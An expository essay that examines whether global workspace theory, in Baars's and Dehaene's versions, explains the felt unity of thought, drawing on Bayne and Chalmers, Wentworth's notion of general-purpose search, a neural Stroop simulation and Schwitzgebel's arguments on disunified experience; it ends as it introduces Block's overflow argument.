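# Global workspace theory as an explanation of the felt unity of thought

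## Felt unity, the workspace idea and general search

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988 as a theory of consciousness. In this theory, the brain contains many specialised processes that run in parallel outside awareness. A person becomes conscious of something when it enters the global workspace, a shared medium of small capacity that makes it available to all these processes. People have long observed that their thinking feels as if one reasoner does it, one thought at a time. The theory raises two questions about this feeling. The first is whether the workspace is what corresponds to it in the brain. The second is whether the workspace does the reasoning, in the sense of finding a way to whatever goal a person has, or only passes information between the processes that do.

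### What people feel

A woman is planning a dinner for six while she talks to a friend on the phone. She hears the friend's voice, smells the onions in the pan, feels the phone against her ear and wonders whether the oven will hold two dishes. All four seem to her to be parts of one experience of standing in her kitchen.

Her thoughts also seem to come one at a time. She can keep planning the menu while her friend tells a story she half knows already, but she stops when the friend asks what to do about a landlord who won't return a deposit. It seems to her that the same someone who was working out how to fit dishes into an oven is now looking for an argument against the landlord, and could go on to a crossword after that.

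Felt unity is the impression that one's thoughts and experiences belong together and come from a single reasoner. Descartes took this impression at face value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001), he could distinguish no parts in his own mind, found himself "clearly one and entire", and inferred that the mind cannot be matter, since matter always has parts. Kant rejected this inference. The impression could also be misleading, because a person who looks inward may fail to notice disunity. Felt unity therefore needs explaining, but it is not by itself evidence that the brain contains any single, unified system.

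### Access unity and phenomenal unity

*What is the Unity of Consciousness?* (Bayne and Chalmers, 2003) distinguishes several relations between experiences that have been called "unity". The colour and the shape of a red book have objectual unity because a person experiences both as belonging to one object. A car and a tree have spatial unity when a person sees them in one space, with the car to the left of the tree. Neither relation connects the smell of onions in the kitchen with the worry about the oven. The two are not about the same object, and it is doubtful that an emotion such as melancholy represents anything in space at all. Subject unity only means that the same person has both experiences at the same time, so it would cover every case, but it is also true by definition and explains nothing.

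Two relations are left that can hold between any pair of experiences and still say something substantive.

Two contents have access unity when they are jointly available to the same person for report, reasoning and the control of action. Bayne and Chalmers give the example of someone who looks at a book while feeling a pain. She can report each separately, but she can also report both together, look in the book for a remedy, or stop reading because reading makes the pain worse. If one state has content P and another has content Q, access unity requires that the conjunction P∧Q be available, not just P and Q separately. The conjunction only has to be available. The woman in the kitchen could connect the onions with the landlord, even if she never does.

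Two experiences have phenomenal unity when a person has them together, as parts of one larger experience. For example, there is something it is like to see a book and something it is like to feel a pain. When the two experiences are unified, there is also something it is like to see the book while feeling the pain.

Access unity concerns what a person can do with information, so an experimenter can test for it fairly directly. Phenomenal unity concerns what the person's experience is like, and testing for it always requires a further assumption. One may also occur without the other, as perhaps happened when George Sperling flashed twelve letters for a quarter of a second and found that people could report most of any one row but only four or five letters of the whole array. On the reading that Bayne and Chalmers favour, each row was accessible but the rows together were not, although there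 was still something it was like to see the whole array. They expect the same wherever information has to pass through a channel of limited capacity, and the global workspace is such a channel. It could give access unity to the few contents that fit into it together, but not to everything a person experiences at a moment.

Both definitions apply to unity at a single time. The single line of thought is a unity over time, as when someone thinks about the menu, then the landlord, then the menu again. The sense of one reasoner is a third kind, closest to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls unity of self-consciousness, the consciousness of oneself as the single subject of many conscious states. A mechanism might account for some of these kinds of unity and not others.

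### The workspace idea

Baars described the workspace as an information exchange, and compared it to a classroom blackboard and a television station. A specialist process does a single kind of work, such as recognising faces, largely on its own. In the passages from his book in the University at Buffalo's *Baars (1988) quotes* (2009), specialist processes compete or cooperate to get a message into the exchange, which then broadcasts it to every other specialist that can use it.

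The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, with Jean-Pierre Changeux and Lionel Naccache, developed a neural version of the theory, the global neuronal workspace, which places the workspace in long-range connections across the cortex. A content's entry is marked by ignition, a sudden, self-sustaining spread of activity. In *Qu’est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux ?*, Dehaene (2026) illustrates the idea with a driver who suddenly realises that the fuel warning lamp is on. The car has the same information, in the sense that a sensor has switched on the lamp, but one program in such a machine can hold information that the others cannot use. The driver, by contrast, can mention the lamp to a passenger, recall where the last petrol station was and drop the idea of a detour.

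Several workspace theorists connect this with felt unity. One of the main predictions Dehaene lists is that a person can consciously process only one mental object at a time, while any other has to wait. Zacks and Jablonka (2023) say in *The evolutionary origins of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates* that the workspace's limited capacity is why conscious experience is "singular, unified, sequential". Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues (2020), in *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis*, credit Baars's workspace with integrating experience at a given moment and over time.

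Limited capacity explains the single line of thought better than it explains why the woman experiences the voice, the onions and the phone together. If only one item fits, she cannot think about the menu until she has finished thinking about the landlord. But a channel that carried strictly one thing at a time would seem to leave out most of the kitchen. Either the "one object" can be a compound of many parts, or the workspace holds several items (Zacks and Jablonka speak of a small number), or much of what the woman thinks she is experiencing at that moment is something she could easily bring to mind but is not yet experiencing.

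### Search that accepts any goal

The remaining part of felt unity is the sense of a reasoner that can think about any problem. *What's General-Purpose Search* (John Wentworth, as johnswentworth, 2022), an essay about what might arise inside trained machine-learning systems, gives a useful description of such a reasoner. It begins with a man whose job over two years had him build a prototype of an office, find housing for thirteen people at two days' notice, deal with neighbours who complained about a party, and ship books abroad by Christmas. He did most of these tasks only once, and did them decently, so he can't have had a separate routine ready for each.

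Wentworth defines general-purpose search as a process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. Its key property is that it is retargetable, meaning that the same machinery produces different plans when given different goals. The process need not solve every possible problem, and it does not include other parts of problem-solving, such as gathering information and carrying out the plan.

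His main example is finding a road route from Los Angeles to Seattle. A route-finding program works on smaller problems, such as how to get from Los Angeles to San Francisco or to Sacramento, rather than writing out whole routes and comparing them. These are route problems too, so the program can call the same procedure again with Sacramento instead of Seattle. Wentworth thinks this reuse is a large part of why retargetable search would develop. A system that keeps meeting subproblems benefits from one compact procedure that accepts any of them.

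One standard algorithm of this family, A* (pronounced "A star"), shows the working in detail. For every place *n* that it has reached, it computes

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the length of the shortest route it has so far from the start to *n*, and h(n) is an estimate of the distance still to go. It then explores onward from the place with the lowest f(n). For h(n) it can use the straight-line distance to the destination, which is the answer to an easier problem, one in which roads do not matter. The estimate suits road maps and would be no help in moderating an online debate. But on a road map it serves almost any pair of towns. Wentworth makes a general point of this: shortcuts in search tend to depend on the environment and much less on the goal, and so a single process can be efficient and still accept many goals.

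In a comment on Wentworth's essay, Oliver Sourbut objected that the definition is too broad. It seems to include the formula for the best-fitting line through a set of points, which gives the right answer without comparing options. Sourbut would reserve "search" for processes that evaluate proposals, even if a skilled reasoner sometimes needs to consider only one before accepting it. This restriction is sensible for questions about the brain. A huge table of ready-made answers would satisfy Wentworth's wording, but people who ask whether a reasoner sits at the centre of the mind don't mean a table.

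With Sourbut's restriction added, a retargetable general search needs four parts:

- A replaceable goal. In the route program this is the destination, and changing Seattle to Denver requires no other change.
- A source of candidates. These can be fragments of a plan, such as a road from one town to the next, as well as complete plans.
- An evaluation of the candidates against the goal. In A* this is f(n), whose second term changes when the destination changes.
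- Control that acts on the evaluation, which means that the result decides what the process explores next, what it drops and when it stops.

The woman planning dinner appears to have all four. Her goal is a meal for six, dishes come to mind, she checks whether each one suits the oven and the guests, and when a dish fails she looks for another. If she learns that the guests are coming for lunch instead, she judges the same dishes by a different standard.

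### A coordinator would do less

It does not follow that the workspace contains those four parts. It could be a coordinator, a mechanism that passes contents between specialist processes without itself weighing options against a goal. Suppose the thought that one guest is a vegetarian enters the workspace. The workspace broadcasts it to memory for recipes, which returns the idea of a lasagne. The workspace then broadcasts that idea, and a process that tracks the kitchen returns the fact that the oven is full. A plan takes shape without the workspace itself making any comparisons.

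In the passages in the University at Buffalo collection, Baars writes that a truly distributed system has no central executive. Different processors act as executives for different jobs and hand control to one another, and the processors "retain the processing initiative". The neural version of the theory is similar. Mashour and colleagues call the workspace a distributed "router", and Dehaene calls it a global and flexible routing system. In his lecture, Dehaene links detecting an error to searching for another way to the answer, but he places this link under self-monitoring, a separate level from the global sharing of information.

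There is also a position in between, in which a workspace system as a whole, specialists included, might carry out a general search even if the medium only routes information. Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy (2013), in *Global Workspace Dynamics*, note that computer systems built on this plan recruit many specialised agents to resolve an ambiguity together. The medium might also supply some of the four parts, for example by holding the current goal where every specialist can read it, while evaluation happens elsewhere. Evidence is therefore most useful when it shows which of the four parts are in the workspace. Finding that the workspace was active while someone solved a problem would not show this, because it would also be active if it only coordinated the specialists.

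### What a counterpart of felt unity would have to be

A brain mechanism could be important for thinking and still have little to do with felt unity. The workspace has to meet four conditions to count as a counterpart of felt unity.

For the theory to be right, the brain must contain a workspace, a medium that takes in contents from many specialized processes, holds only a few at a time and sends them widely. Widespread connections would not show that it exists, since information could travel along them in many separate streams.

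A person must also have only one workspace. It can span several brain areas, provided they share the same content. Baars and colleagues observe that the cortex and thalamus have many anatomical hubs although conscious percepts are unitary. Mashour and colleagues describe hub areas with different specialities that exchange information so quickly that what reaches one soon reaches the rest. If vision and planning each had a small workspace and only occasionally exchanged information, the theory would have described something real, but not something that corresponds to the single reasoner.

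Next, the workspace has to divide when felt unity divides. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the large bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these patients seem unified in daily life, but in some laboratory tests each hemisphere guides its own responses using information the other lacks. If the workspace is the counterpart of felt unity, it should be split to the same extent as the patient's unity. A mismatch in either direction would count against that claim.

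Finally, the workspace has to be more than the machinery for reporting experience. Most experiments on consciousness rely on people to say what they noticed, so a network that becomes active when they notice something may be preparing the answer. Mashour and colleagues hold that conscious access, in which a content is available for report, reasoning and flexible control, can occur whether or not the person reports anything. They point to experiments that try to remove the report. If the activity disappeared when people no longer had to answer, the workspace would at best correspond to how people describe their experience.

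All four conditions bear mainly on access unity. A workspace that met them would explain why a person's thoughts are jointly available, but explaining phenomenal unity would require one more premise. Workspace theorists supply one. Dehaene and Naccache write, in a sentence that Mashour and colleagues repeat, that global availability "is what we subjectively experience as a conscious state". Someone who rejects that identification can accept the workspace and still regard phenomenal unity as unexplained.

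### Two questions with separate answers

The answers can differ because the four conditions don't include goals or evaluation, and the four parts of search don't include unity. The workspace could be like a family calendar on a kitchen wall, which is single and small, and which everyone in the house reads and writes on. The calendar keeps the household's plans in one place, but the family does the planning. This would give a deflationary explanation of the impression of one reasoner. Every goal and result a person is aware of passes through the same medium, so they would all seem to come from the same source, even if different processes had worked them out.

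Search is also possible without felt unity. The route program has all four parts of search within its domain, but this gives no reason to credit it with felt unity. Brains may also search without awareness. Wentworth describes planning a trip to the grocery store. A person with a full calendar settles the time before choosing a shop, because time is the tight constraint, and goes straight home afterwards if they are buying frozen food. He adds that most of this reasoning is unconscious. If he is right, at least some retargetable search takes place outside the workspace, and several such searches could run at once in the same brain.

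## How a workspace selects and broadcasts a content

If several processes in one brain can work on different problems at once, the brain needs a way to select which of their results reach all the others. In workspace theory, a competition selects each result, and each winner influences the next competition.

### One cycle

Baars (1988), in *A cognitive theory of consciousness*, uses the children's rhyme "I scream, you scream, we all scream for ice cream" as an example. Speakers leave no silence between most words, so the ear receives a continuous string of sounds in which "I scream" and "ice cream" are the same.

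Several specialist processes analyse the string of sounds in parallel. One compares the sounds with known words and finds that the opening could be "I", "ice" or "ah". Others deal with grammar, meaning and the speaker's intention. None has enough information to recover the sentence alone.

Each candidate reading has a level of activation, a number that represents its chance of becoming conscious. Processes raise or lower this number. The vocabulary process supports both "I" and "ice", while the grammar process adds more to "I" because English sentences rarely open with "ice". The processes that support the same reading form a coalition, and the reading with the most activation is selected. Dehaene (2026) gives the same rule in a lecture, saying that a single coalition sends its output to the workspace at any moment.

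The workspace then broadcasts "I scream" to every specialist process. Most don't use it, but it changes what a few do next. The grammar process had predicted "at" after "scream", but the next syllable is "you", so it starts to treat "I scream" as a complete clause. The meaning process links the screaming with fear. The process that infers the speaker's purpose detects that nobody is screaming, which makes a joke more likely. When the opening sounds return at the end of the rhyme, they follow "for", so the grammar process now supports a noun, and "ice cream" wins over "I scream". The sounds are the same both times, but the earlier broadcasts have changed the receiving processes, and their new bids produce a different winner.

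In the later version by Baars and colleagues, receivers also send signals back to the source of the broadcast. They compare this to a fire alarm, which goes to everyone because nobody knows in advance who will be needed. The fire department then finds the source and deals with it directly. They estimate that a broadcast lasts 100 to 200 milliseconds.

Baars estimated that a cycle lasts about 100 milliseconds, based on Blumenthal's 1977 review of perception experiments. People tend to fuse events that fall within the same window of 50 to 250 milliseconds. For example, they may see two lights flashing in different places as one moving light. Such findings are reasonable evidence for the length of a cycle in perception, but only weak evidence for its length in thought. Baars himself calls 100 milliseconds absurdly short for a contest between two thoughts or two courses of action, which can take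 minutes or hours.

He also found a difficulty in the cycle, which he named the Threshold Paradox. A content needs the support of many processes before the workspace will broadcast it, but it needs a broadcast to recruit that support. He offered two solutions and could not choose between them. There might be a series of smaller workspaces, each reaching more processes than the one before, so that a content gathers support on its way up. Or every content might enter the workspace too briefly for the person to report it, and stay only if it recruits enough support. Both solutions complicate the idea that the workspace is the counterpart of felt unity, because only the last workspace in a series would be single, and momentary access would mean that contents could be in the workspace without the person being able to report them.

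### Contexts

The competition in the rhyme depends on knowledge of English that the listener does not think about. Baars calls such knowledge a context, which he defines as an unconscious representation that shapes and evokes conscious experiences.

One of his examples comes from vision. A person in a small cinema looks at a metal disk, which appears white. Someone lights a cigarette, and the smoke reveals a narrow, powerful beam of light aimed at the disk. The disk now looks black, although the light coming from it has not changed. The visual system had assumed ordinary room lighting and attributed the disk's brightness to its surface. It now attributes the brightness to the beam.

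Contexts also include the concepts behind a thought and the assumptions that two people share in conversation. These contexts can become conscious when something violates them. Baars tells of a boy with no money who walks for three hours on a hot December day and buys a gallon of ice cream. Readers tend to notice their assumptions that buying requires money and that December is usually cold, which they would rely on unconsciously when reading about an ordinary trip to a shop.

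The contexts that matter most for a line of thought are goal contexts. When a person tries to recall a word, a goal context brings candidate words to mind, though the goal is not one of them. Baars describes a driver who means to stop at a grocery store on the way home but drives straight home. The routine of driving home ran without conscious attention, and the new goal was not conscious when the driver needed to turn. So a goal may have to enter the workspace to change a routine, but once it is part of the context, it can guide thought and action without entering again.

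A goal that acts as a context explains the single line of thought better than limited capacity alone does. A channel that holds one item at a time could carry a recipe, then a thought about the landlord, then a tune, with no connection between them. But if the goal of cooking for six remains active as a context, it will keep favouring thoughts about dishes over thoughts about the landlord, and the woman will keep thinking about the menu until another goal replaces this one.

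Baars and colleagues restate his proposal that contexts, the implicit frames that shape the objects of consciousness, also make up the observing self. On this view, the workspace explains why thoughts come one at a time, and lasting contexts explain why they seem to come from one person. Felt unity would then correspond to the workspace together with its contexts.

A theorist could postulate a context for almost any content that enters the workspace, so the idea needs independent measures. Baars proposes two. Priming tasks can test whether the information in a supposed context affects responses to related material. Surprise can show that an event has violated an expectation, and a change in heart rate can reveal surprise even in infants, who cannot describe what they expected.

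### What the workspace is for, and why contents take turns

For Baars, the main use of a workspace is to solve problems that no single specialist can solve. These include new problems, such as learning to ride a bicycle, and problems with poor or ambiguous information. Since nobody can know in advance which specialist has the missing knowledge, the problem has to go to all of them. This is slow, but once the specialists have found a reliable solution, one of them can take over the task and leave the workspace free. A second use is to update many specialists at once, for example about where a person parked the car.

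Baars supports the claim of wide broadcasting with the errors that people notice in a spoken sentence. They catch mistakes in pronunciation, vocabulary, grammar, meaning and politeness. Each depends on a different set of rules, so the sentence must somehow reach all the systems that apply them. This is a good argument for wide availability, but it does not show that the systems receive the sentence through one shared medium, because separate pathways from hearing could also deliver it.

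Baars's explanation of why contents take turns begins with internal consistency. The Necker cube is a line drawing that people can see in two orientations, and they switch between the two without ever seeing a mixture. Similarly, he says, nobody can have two meanings of the word "book" in mind at once, although there is evidence that unconscious processes keep both active. In the theory, a message stays in the workspace only if other processes do not oppose it strongly. Two messages that cannot merge have to appear one after the other, so the workspace is serial.

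Baars derives limited capacity from the same requirement, since a consistent message has to exclude "irrelevant or contradictory" ones. But this only justifies excluding contradictory messages, because an irrelevant message can be consistent with the one being broadcast, as the smell of onions is with a dispute about a deposit. He also argues that there is only one "system as a whole", so if all of it must receive the same message, only one message can go out at a time. But this assumes that a specialist cannot receive two broadcasts at once and use whichever it needs. In 2013, Baars and colleagues acknowledged that the functional reason for the limit still had no satisfactory explanation.

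Baars assumes for simplicity that exactly one message fits into a cycle, and says that the evidence could not decide the matter. Someone reading a sentence seems to see the print and hear an inner voice at the same time. Baars suggests that the two alternate quickly and that the reader perceives them together only in retrospect, as a passenger on a curving train can look back at carriages that have already gone past a point. If he is right, the woman in the kitchen never has the voice, the onions and the phone in her workspace at the same time.

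### From neurons to ignition

Baars allowed the workspace to be spread across several places. He observed that a group of experts with megaphones would work just as well as a group with one blackboard, if switching on any megaphone switched off all the others. The neural version of the theory uses this kind of arrangement.

In *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks* (1998), Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux divide the cortex into two kinds of circuit. Specialist processors have mainly local and medium-range connections. Workspace neurons have long axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, and exchange signals with similar neurons in distant areas. They connect processors for perception, movement, long-term memory, evaluation and attention. Workspace neurons occur in many parts of the cortex in varying proportions. Dehaene and his colleagues expect them to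 be especially common in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper side of the frontal lobe, and in the inferior parietal cortex further back.

Ascending connections carry the processors' results to workspace neurons. Descending connections from workspace neurons then amplify some processors and suppress others, which affects what can enter next. The long axons excite their targets, but some of those targets are inhibitory neurons, so an active pattern in the workspace can silence the remaining workspace neurons. This mutual inhibition prevents other patterns from forming, so the workspace holds only one at a time.

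Ignition results from amplification around these loops. If a processor excites some workspace neurons that excite it in return, and each trip around the loop returns 80 per cent of the activity, about a tenth is left after ten trips. At 120 per cent, the activity is about six times as strong after ten trips. These percentages are illustrative, but a neuron's response can rise steeply once its input passes a certain level, so the same loop may damp weak activity and amplify stronger activity. A small difference in the input then determines whether the signal dies out or grows until inhibition and the neurons' own limits stop it. Once established, the active pattern can sustain itself without the stimulus.

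This growth would also ease the Threshold Paradox. The broadcast could start before a content had all its support, because the content would gain the rest as its activity spread.

According to Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, ignition begins roughly 250 milliseconds after a stimulus and spreads to the prefrontal cortex and many other connected circuits. It also strengthens activity in the circuits that first extracted the information. A stimulus too weak to become conscious produces a limited wave of activity in specialist circuits that soon fades. A stimulus exactly at the threshold should cause ignition on some trials and a fading wave on the rest, with few cases in between. Brain recordings can test these predictions.

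Neither version gives an exact rule for deciding which part of a network is the workspace. Kanai (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory*, points out that having many connections is not enough to make a group of neurons a workspace. Some neurons in the group could receive signals from everywhere and others could send signals everywhere, but with no route between the two sets, the group would pass nothing on. Kanai's mathematical criterion measures which internal states of a candidate group the rest of the network can produce, and which of those states then affect the rest of the network. A good candidate has several independent states that meet both requirements, and it links many sources with many targets. Kanai leaves open which of these properties conscious access requires.

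### A simulation that learns to name colours

Dehaene and colleagues built a small artificial network to show how a workspace could take over when habits fail. They chose the Stroop task, in which a person sees a colour word such as "red" printed in green ink and has to name the colour of the ink. Reading the word is a stronger habit than naming the colour, so it interferes.

The network had four input units for colour words, four for ink colours and four output units for the names. Direct connections ran from each word and each colour to its name, and those from the words were stronger. A separate set of workspace units had random, patchy connections to and from the processors. An excitatory unit *i* computed its activity as

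Sᵢ = sigmoid(Aᵢ × F(Dᵢ)),

where the sigmoid function turns any input into a value between 0 and 1. Aᵢ is the unit's ordinary input and Dᵢ is the descending signal from higher units. The function F approaches 0 when the descending signal is strongly negative, equals 1 when there is none, and approaches 2 when it is strongly positive. Workspace units could therefore cancel a processor's ordinary input or nearly double it.

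After each response the network received a reward signal R, which was +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an error. The reward acted on three things:

- Lasting connections. The strength of a connection between two excitatory units changed by εR × S₁ × (2S₂ − 1), where S₁ is the activity of the sending unit, S₂ that of the receiving unit and ε a learning rate. After a correct answer, a connection between two active units grew stronger. After an error it grew weaker.
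- The stability of the workspace. An error halved the temporary strength of the connections between active workspace units, so the current pattern tended to break up and another could replace it.
- Vigilance, a signal that made all the workspace units more responsive. It fell by a tenth of its value after each correct answer, and after an error it rose half of the way to its maximum of 1. From a level of 0.2, a single error would raise it to 0.6, and about ten correct answers in a row would bring it back.

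When the network only had to name a colour with no word present, or read a word in conflicting ink, the direct connections were enough without the workspace, and vigilance fell.

In the run that the paper illustrates, the task changed without warning after trial 20, and the network had to name the ink colour despite a conflicting word. At first it kept naming the word. The errors raised vigilance, and the workspace suddenly became active. For about 30 trials its patterns varied partly at random, and patterns that led to wrong answers tended not to return. Eventually one pattern became stable. It amplified the colour processors, suppressed the word processors and remained active between trials. In repeated simulations with different starting connections, the network always found such a pattern, after roughly 5 to 50 trials.

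During the period of effort that followed, the workspace stayed active even on trials where the word and the ink agreed. Whenever its activity lapsed, the network made an error, which immediately reactivated it. Meanwhile, each correct answer strengthened the direct route from colours to names. The runs of correct answers without workspace activity grew longer, until the processors could do the task alone and the workspace became inactive. But if the network had to wait before answering, even simple colour naming required the workspace, because its loops kept the information active after the stimulus had gone.

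The rise and fall of workspace activity fits Baars's view that the workspace handles new problems and then hands them to specialists. The simulation also performs a kind of search, in which the workspace produces varied candidates and the reward determines whether each pattern stays or breaks up. But the evaluation comes from outside the workspace, and the network tests each candidate by giving a real answer, so the search is trial and error rather than planning. The fuller theory, however, connects the workspace to evaluation circuits that could judge a content before the person acts on it.

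The goal is harder to find in the simulation. A route program accepts a new destination as an input, and a person can follow the instruction "name the ink" without first making mistakes for 30 trials. The network has no input for instructions, so its goal exists only in the pattern of rewards. *Apophatic science*, a later paper on computer models of consciousness, similarly describes this workspace as a forum that combines reward, vigilance and input through reinforcement learning, without explicit rules. The network also needs starting connections varied enough to already contain a suitable pattern. Dehaene and colleagues acknowledge that learning many tasks would raise the question of how much variety is needed, and that the model has no representation of itself.

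### Capacity and selection in the different versions

Versions of the theory differ on how much the workspace holds. Baars assumed one consistent message per cycle, and the 1998 model allows one active pattern. Baars and colleagues later wrote of one to four unrelated items. Dehaene and Naccache say the workspace can attend to only one representation at a time, although they put human working memory at three or four slots. These numbers need not conflict if one representation can combine several items. But the claim that the workspace holds a single content is then hard to test unless the theory also specifies what can belong to one representation. If whatever a person experiences together counts as one content, the theory assumes the unity it was supposed to explain.

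In all versions of the theory, selection depends on both salience and current goals. For Baars, a surprising event can clear the workspace, while goal contexts favour contents that bear on what the person is doing. In the Stroop simulation, the stronger signal wins as long as habit is enough. After learning, the workspace lets the weaker colour signal win because it serves the task. *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness* (2001), an early statement of the neural theory, treats attention as a prerequisite of consciousness, so even a strong stimulus may fail to enter the workspace if attention is elsewhere. Dehaene and Naccache add that entry depends on whether another content already occupies the workspace. The woman in the kitchen may miss her friend's question because it was quiet, because she was concentrating on the oven, or because it came just after another thought.

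The versions differ more clearly on whether anything controls the competition. Baars rules out a central executive but accepts that the brain has executive processes, which he identifies with goal contexts. These have to work in a decentralised system and can use the workspace only as a government uses broadcasting. In the 1998 model, workspace neurons amplify and suppress the processors, so the workspace partly controls them. Reward and vigilance act on the workspace from outside. Neither version includes a further reasoner that reads the contents and chooses among them.

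### Global availability and self-monitoring

Dehaene and Naccache now separate two capacities that the word "consciousness" can cover. Global availability (C1) is the capacity to select a piece of information and, by broadcasting it, make it available for flexible processing. Self-monitoring (C2) is a system's capacity to gather information about itself and use it in reasoning. It includes detecting one's own errors, knowing what one does not know, and judging how likely one's current state is to reach a goal.

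Global availability can explain one part of the impression of a single reasoner, which is that the woman can combine facts from different specialists. The other part, her sense that she is the one combining them, seems to require some representation of herself, which belongs to self-monitoring (C2). Self-monitoring also includes judging whether the current plan will produce dinner for six, which is the evaluation that a general search needs.

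How much global availability and self-monitoring depend on each other remains unclear. Dehaene and Naccache write that a system must maintain a model of its own capacities to route information appropriately, which would make self-monitoring part of a good workspace. But they also think a language model early in its training has a workspace with no apparent self-monitoring. If that is correct, a workspace can make contents widely available without any process that judges them against a goal.

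## Philosophical arguments on whether broadcasting unifies experience

Even without self-monitoring, a workspace would send everything it contains to the same specialist processes. This alone might be enough to unify a person's experience. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel sketches the reasoning in *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)*. If a person has only one workspace, and its contents can combine flexibly, one would expect them to form one experience. The argument has four steps:

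1. A content is conscious if and only if the workspace broadcasts it.
2. Everything the workspace broadcasts reaches the same consumers, meaning the processes for speech, memory, planning and action that use it.
3. So all the contents a person is conscious of at a given time are jointly available.
4. So the person's experience at that time is unified.

Step 1 is the central claim of workspace theory, and step 2 describes a broadcast. Step 3 does not quite follow from them, because two contents can reach the same consumers without those consumers being able to combine them. Vraný (2017), in *Naturalizing the Unity of Consciousness*, gives an example based on Dehaene and Naccache's proposal that each broadcast keeps the format of the specialist process it came from. A consumer can then use only the parts of the broadcast that its existing connections allow it to interpret. If no connection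 links the process that represents numbers with the one that represents colours, a person cannot experience the number seven as green. She can still join the two in language, by thinking the sentence "seven is green".

The argument therefore needs the premise that consumers can combine what they receive. This is plausible for speech and deliberate reasoning, which matter most for access unity. Anyone who can say "I hear music" and "I taste beer" can normally say both in one sentence. With this premise, the argument implies that all contents in the workspace at the same time are access-unified.

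If "unified" means access unity, step 4 only repeats step 3. If it means phenomenal unity, the argument needs a further premise, that jointly available contents are also experienced together. Bayne and Chalmers doubt that an account of how the brain handles information can supply that premise. They say it is unclear, for example, why integrating information or processing it serially should produce phenomenal unity rather than just access unity.

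Dehaene and Naccache's claim that global availability is what people experience as a conscious state does not quite supply the missing premise. It implies that broadcasting the music gives an experience of music and broadcasting the beer gives an experience of beer. For an experience of music with beer, the workspace would have to broadcast a content that includes both. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *The Disunity of Consciousness in Everyday Experience*, says that workspace theory implies unity only if the workspace normally turns whatever it is processing into a single representation, and he sees no clear reason to accept that addition.

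Bayne and Chalmers use the same gap to argue against a large family of theories on which a mental state is conscious because its content plays a certain role, such as guiding speech and reasoning. On such a theory, two contents could each play that role while their conjunction did not. This already happens with beliefs, since a person can believe P and, in another compartment of her mind, believe not-P, without believing their conjunction. Bayne and Chalmers find it plausible that all of a person's experiences at one time are necessarily unified, so they count it against a theory if it allows exceptions.

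They think unity is necessary mainly because they cannot conceive of a person having two experiences at once without there being something it is like to have both. The philosopher Susan Hurley, whom they quote, had a good answer. If someone's experience were only partly unified, there would be nothing it was like to have that whole arrangement, so nobody should expect to be able to imagine it. In any case, a workspace theorist who wants to explain felt unity in humans does not need unity to be necessary. It would be enough if human brains normally broadcast combined contents.

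### Hearing music, tasting beer and feeling relaxed

In *A Model of Disunified Human Experience* (2026), Schwitzgebel describes someone at a bar who hears music, tastes beer and feels pleasantly relaxed. Most philosophers would say that she has one experience of all three together. But if the workspace takes one content per cycle, as Baars assumed, it broadcasts the music, the beer and the mood one after another. The argument from broadcasting applies only to contents that share the workspace, so it would not show that these three are unified.

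A workspace theorist could answer that the music, the beer and the mood enter the workspace as a single content with many parts. This fits the view of William James, who held, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a person with a unified consciousness has one experience with a complex content, rather than many experiences joined together. He imagined giving each of twelve men one word of a twelve-word sentence. However hard each man thinks of his own word, nobody is conscious of the whole sentence.

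This answer works well for contents that a person uses together. Vraný's example is a player in a racket sport, who watches the opponent's stroke, listens for the sound that distinguishes a slice from a smash, and feels the position of her body. These signals have been useful together, so the circuits that carry them have formed connections and sustain one another's activity. The signals could plausibly enter the workspace as one pattern.

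The music, the beer and the mood have no such task in common, so something else would have to join them. If another process does this before they enter the workspace, the workspace distributes their unity but does not create it. Vraný notes that the brain may combine the colour and shape of an object by a different mechanism from the workspace. If the workspace itself joins them, it has to handle all three at once, and it is unclear in what sense it takes only one content. Vraný thinks the workspace can sustain several loops of activity at once, which would help it handle all three. But in the 1998 simulation by Dehaene and his colleagues, an active pattern suppresses competing patterns, which prevents this.

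Another answer is that the three contents follow one another so quickly that they seem simultaneous, as Baars suggested for someone who sees print while hearing an inner voice. At 100 milliseconds per cycle, the music, the beer and the mood would together take about 300 milliseconds. A short-term memory could hold the first two until the third arrived and then return all three to the workspace as a set. The person could then report them together, which would give her access unity after a short delay.

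This explains phenomenal unity less well. If the music is conscious while memory holds it, a content can be conscious without being in the workspace, and step 1 is false. If it isn't, the person experienced the three contents one at a time and only later judged that she had experienced them together. Schwitzgebel compares this to holding three balls, which can be together in the hand now without having been together a moment ago. In the same way, a single memory of three experiences does not show that the person had them as one experience. Rapid succession can therefore explain felt unity, since felt unity is an impression, but it explains that impression as a mistake about the moments just before.

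The simplest answer is that a person experiences only what she attends to. While she is absorbed in the music, she has no experience of the beer or of being relaxed. This is the standard version of workspace theory, and Schwitzgebel notes that it rules out a constant conscious experience of background sounds. Seriality is then no longer a problem, because the three experiences that seemed to need joining did not occur at the same time.

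Many people find this hard to believe because they can feel their feet in their shoes whenever they check. In *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel discusses the usual response. A child may think the refrigerator light is always on because it is on every time she opens the door, and people may make the same mistake about feeling their feet. Checking could produce the sensation, or it could spread attention thinly over many things, so that the person is conscious of the gist of a scene and knows that details are there without experiencing them.

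But Schwitzgebel adds that the opposite mistake is equally possible. Someone who cannot remember how her feet felt two minutes ago may have felt them and forgotten. Introspection changes the experience being observed, and memory loses some of it, so neither can settle whether people experience more than they attend to.

### Does experience exceed access?

Ned Block, the philosopher who distinguished access consciousness from phenomenal consciousness, argues that experience overflows access, meaning that a person experiences more at one moment than she can report or reason about. The main example in this debate is Sperling's 1960 experiment.

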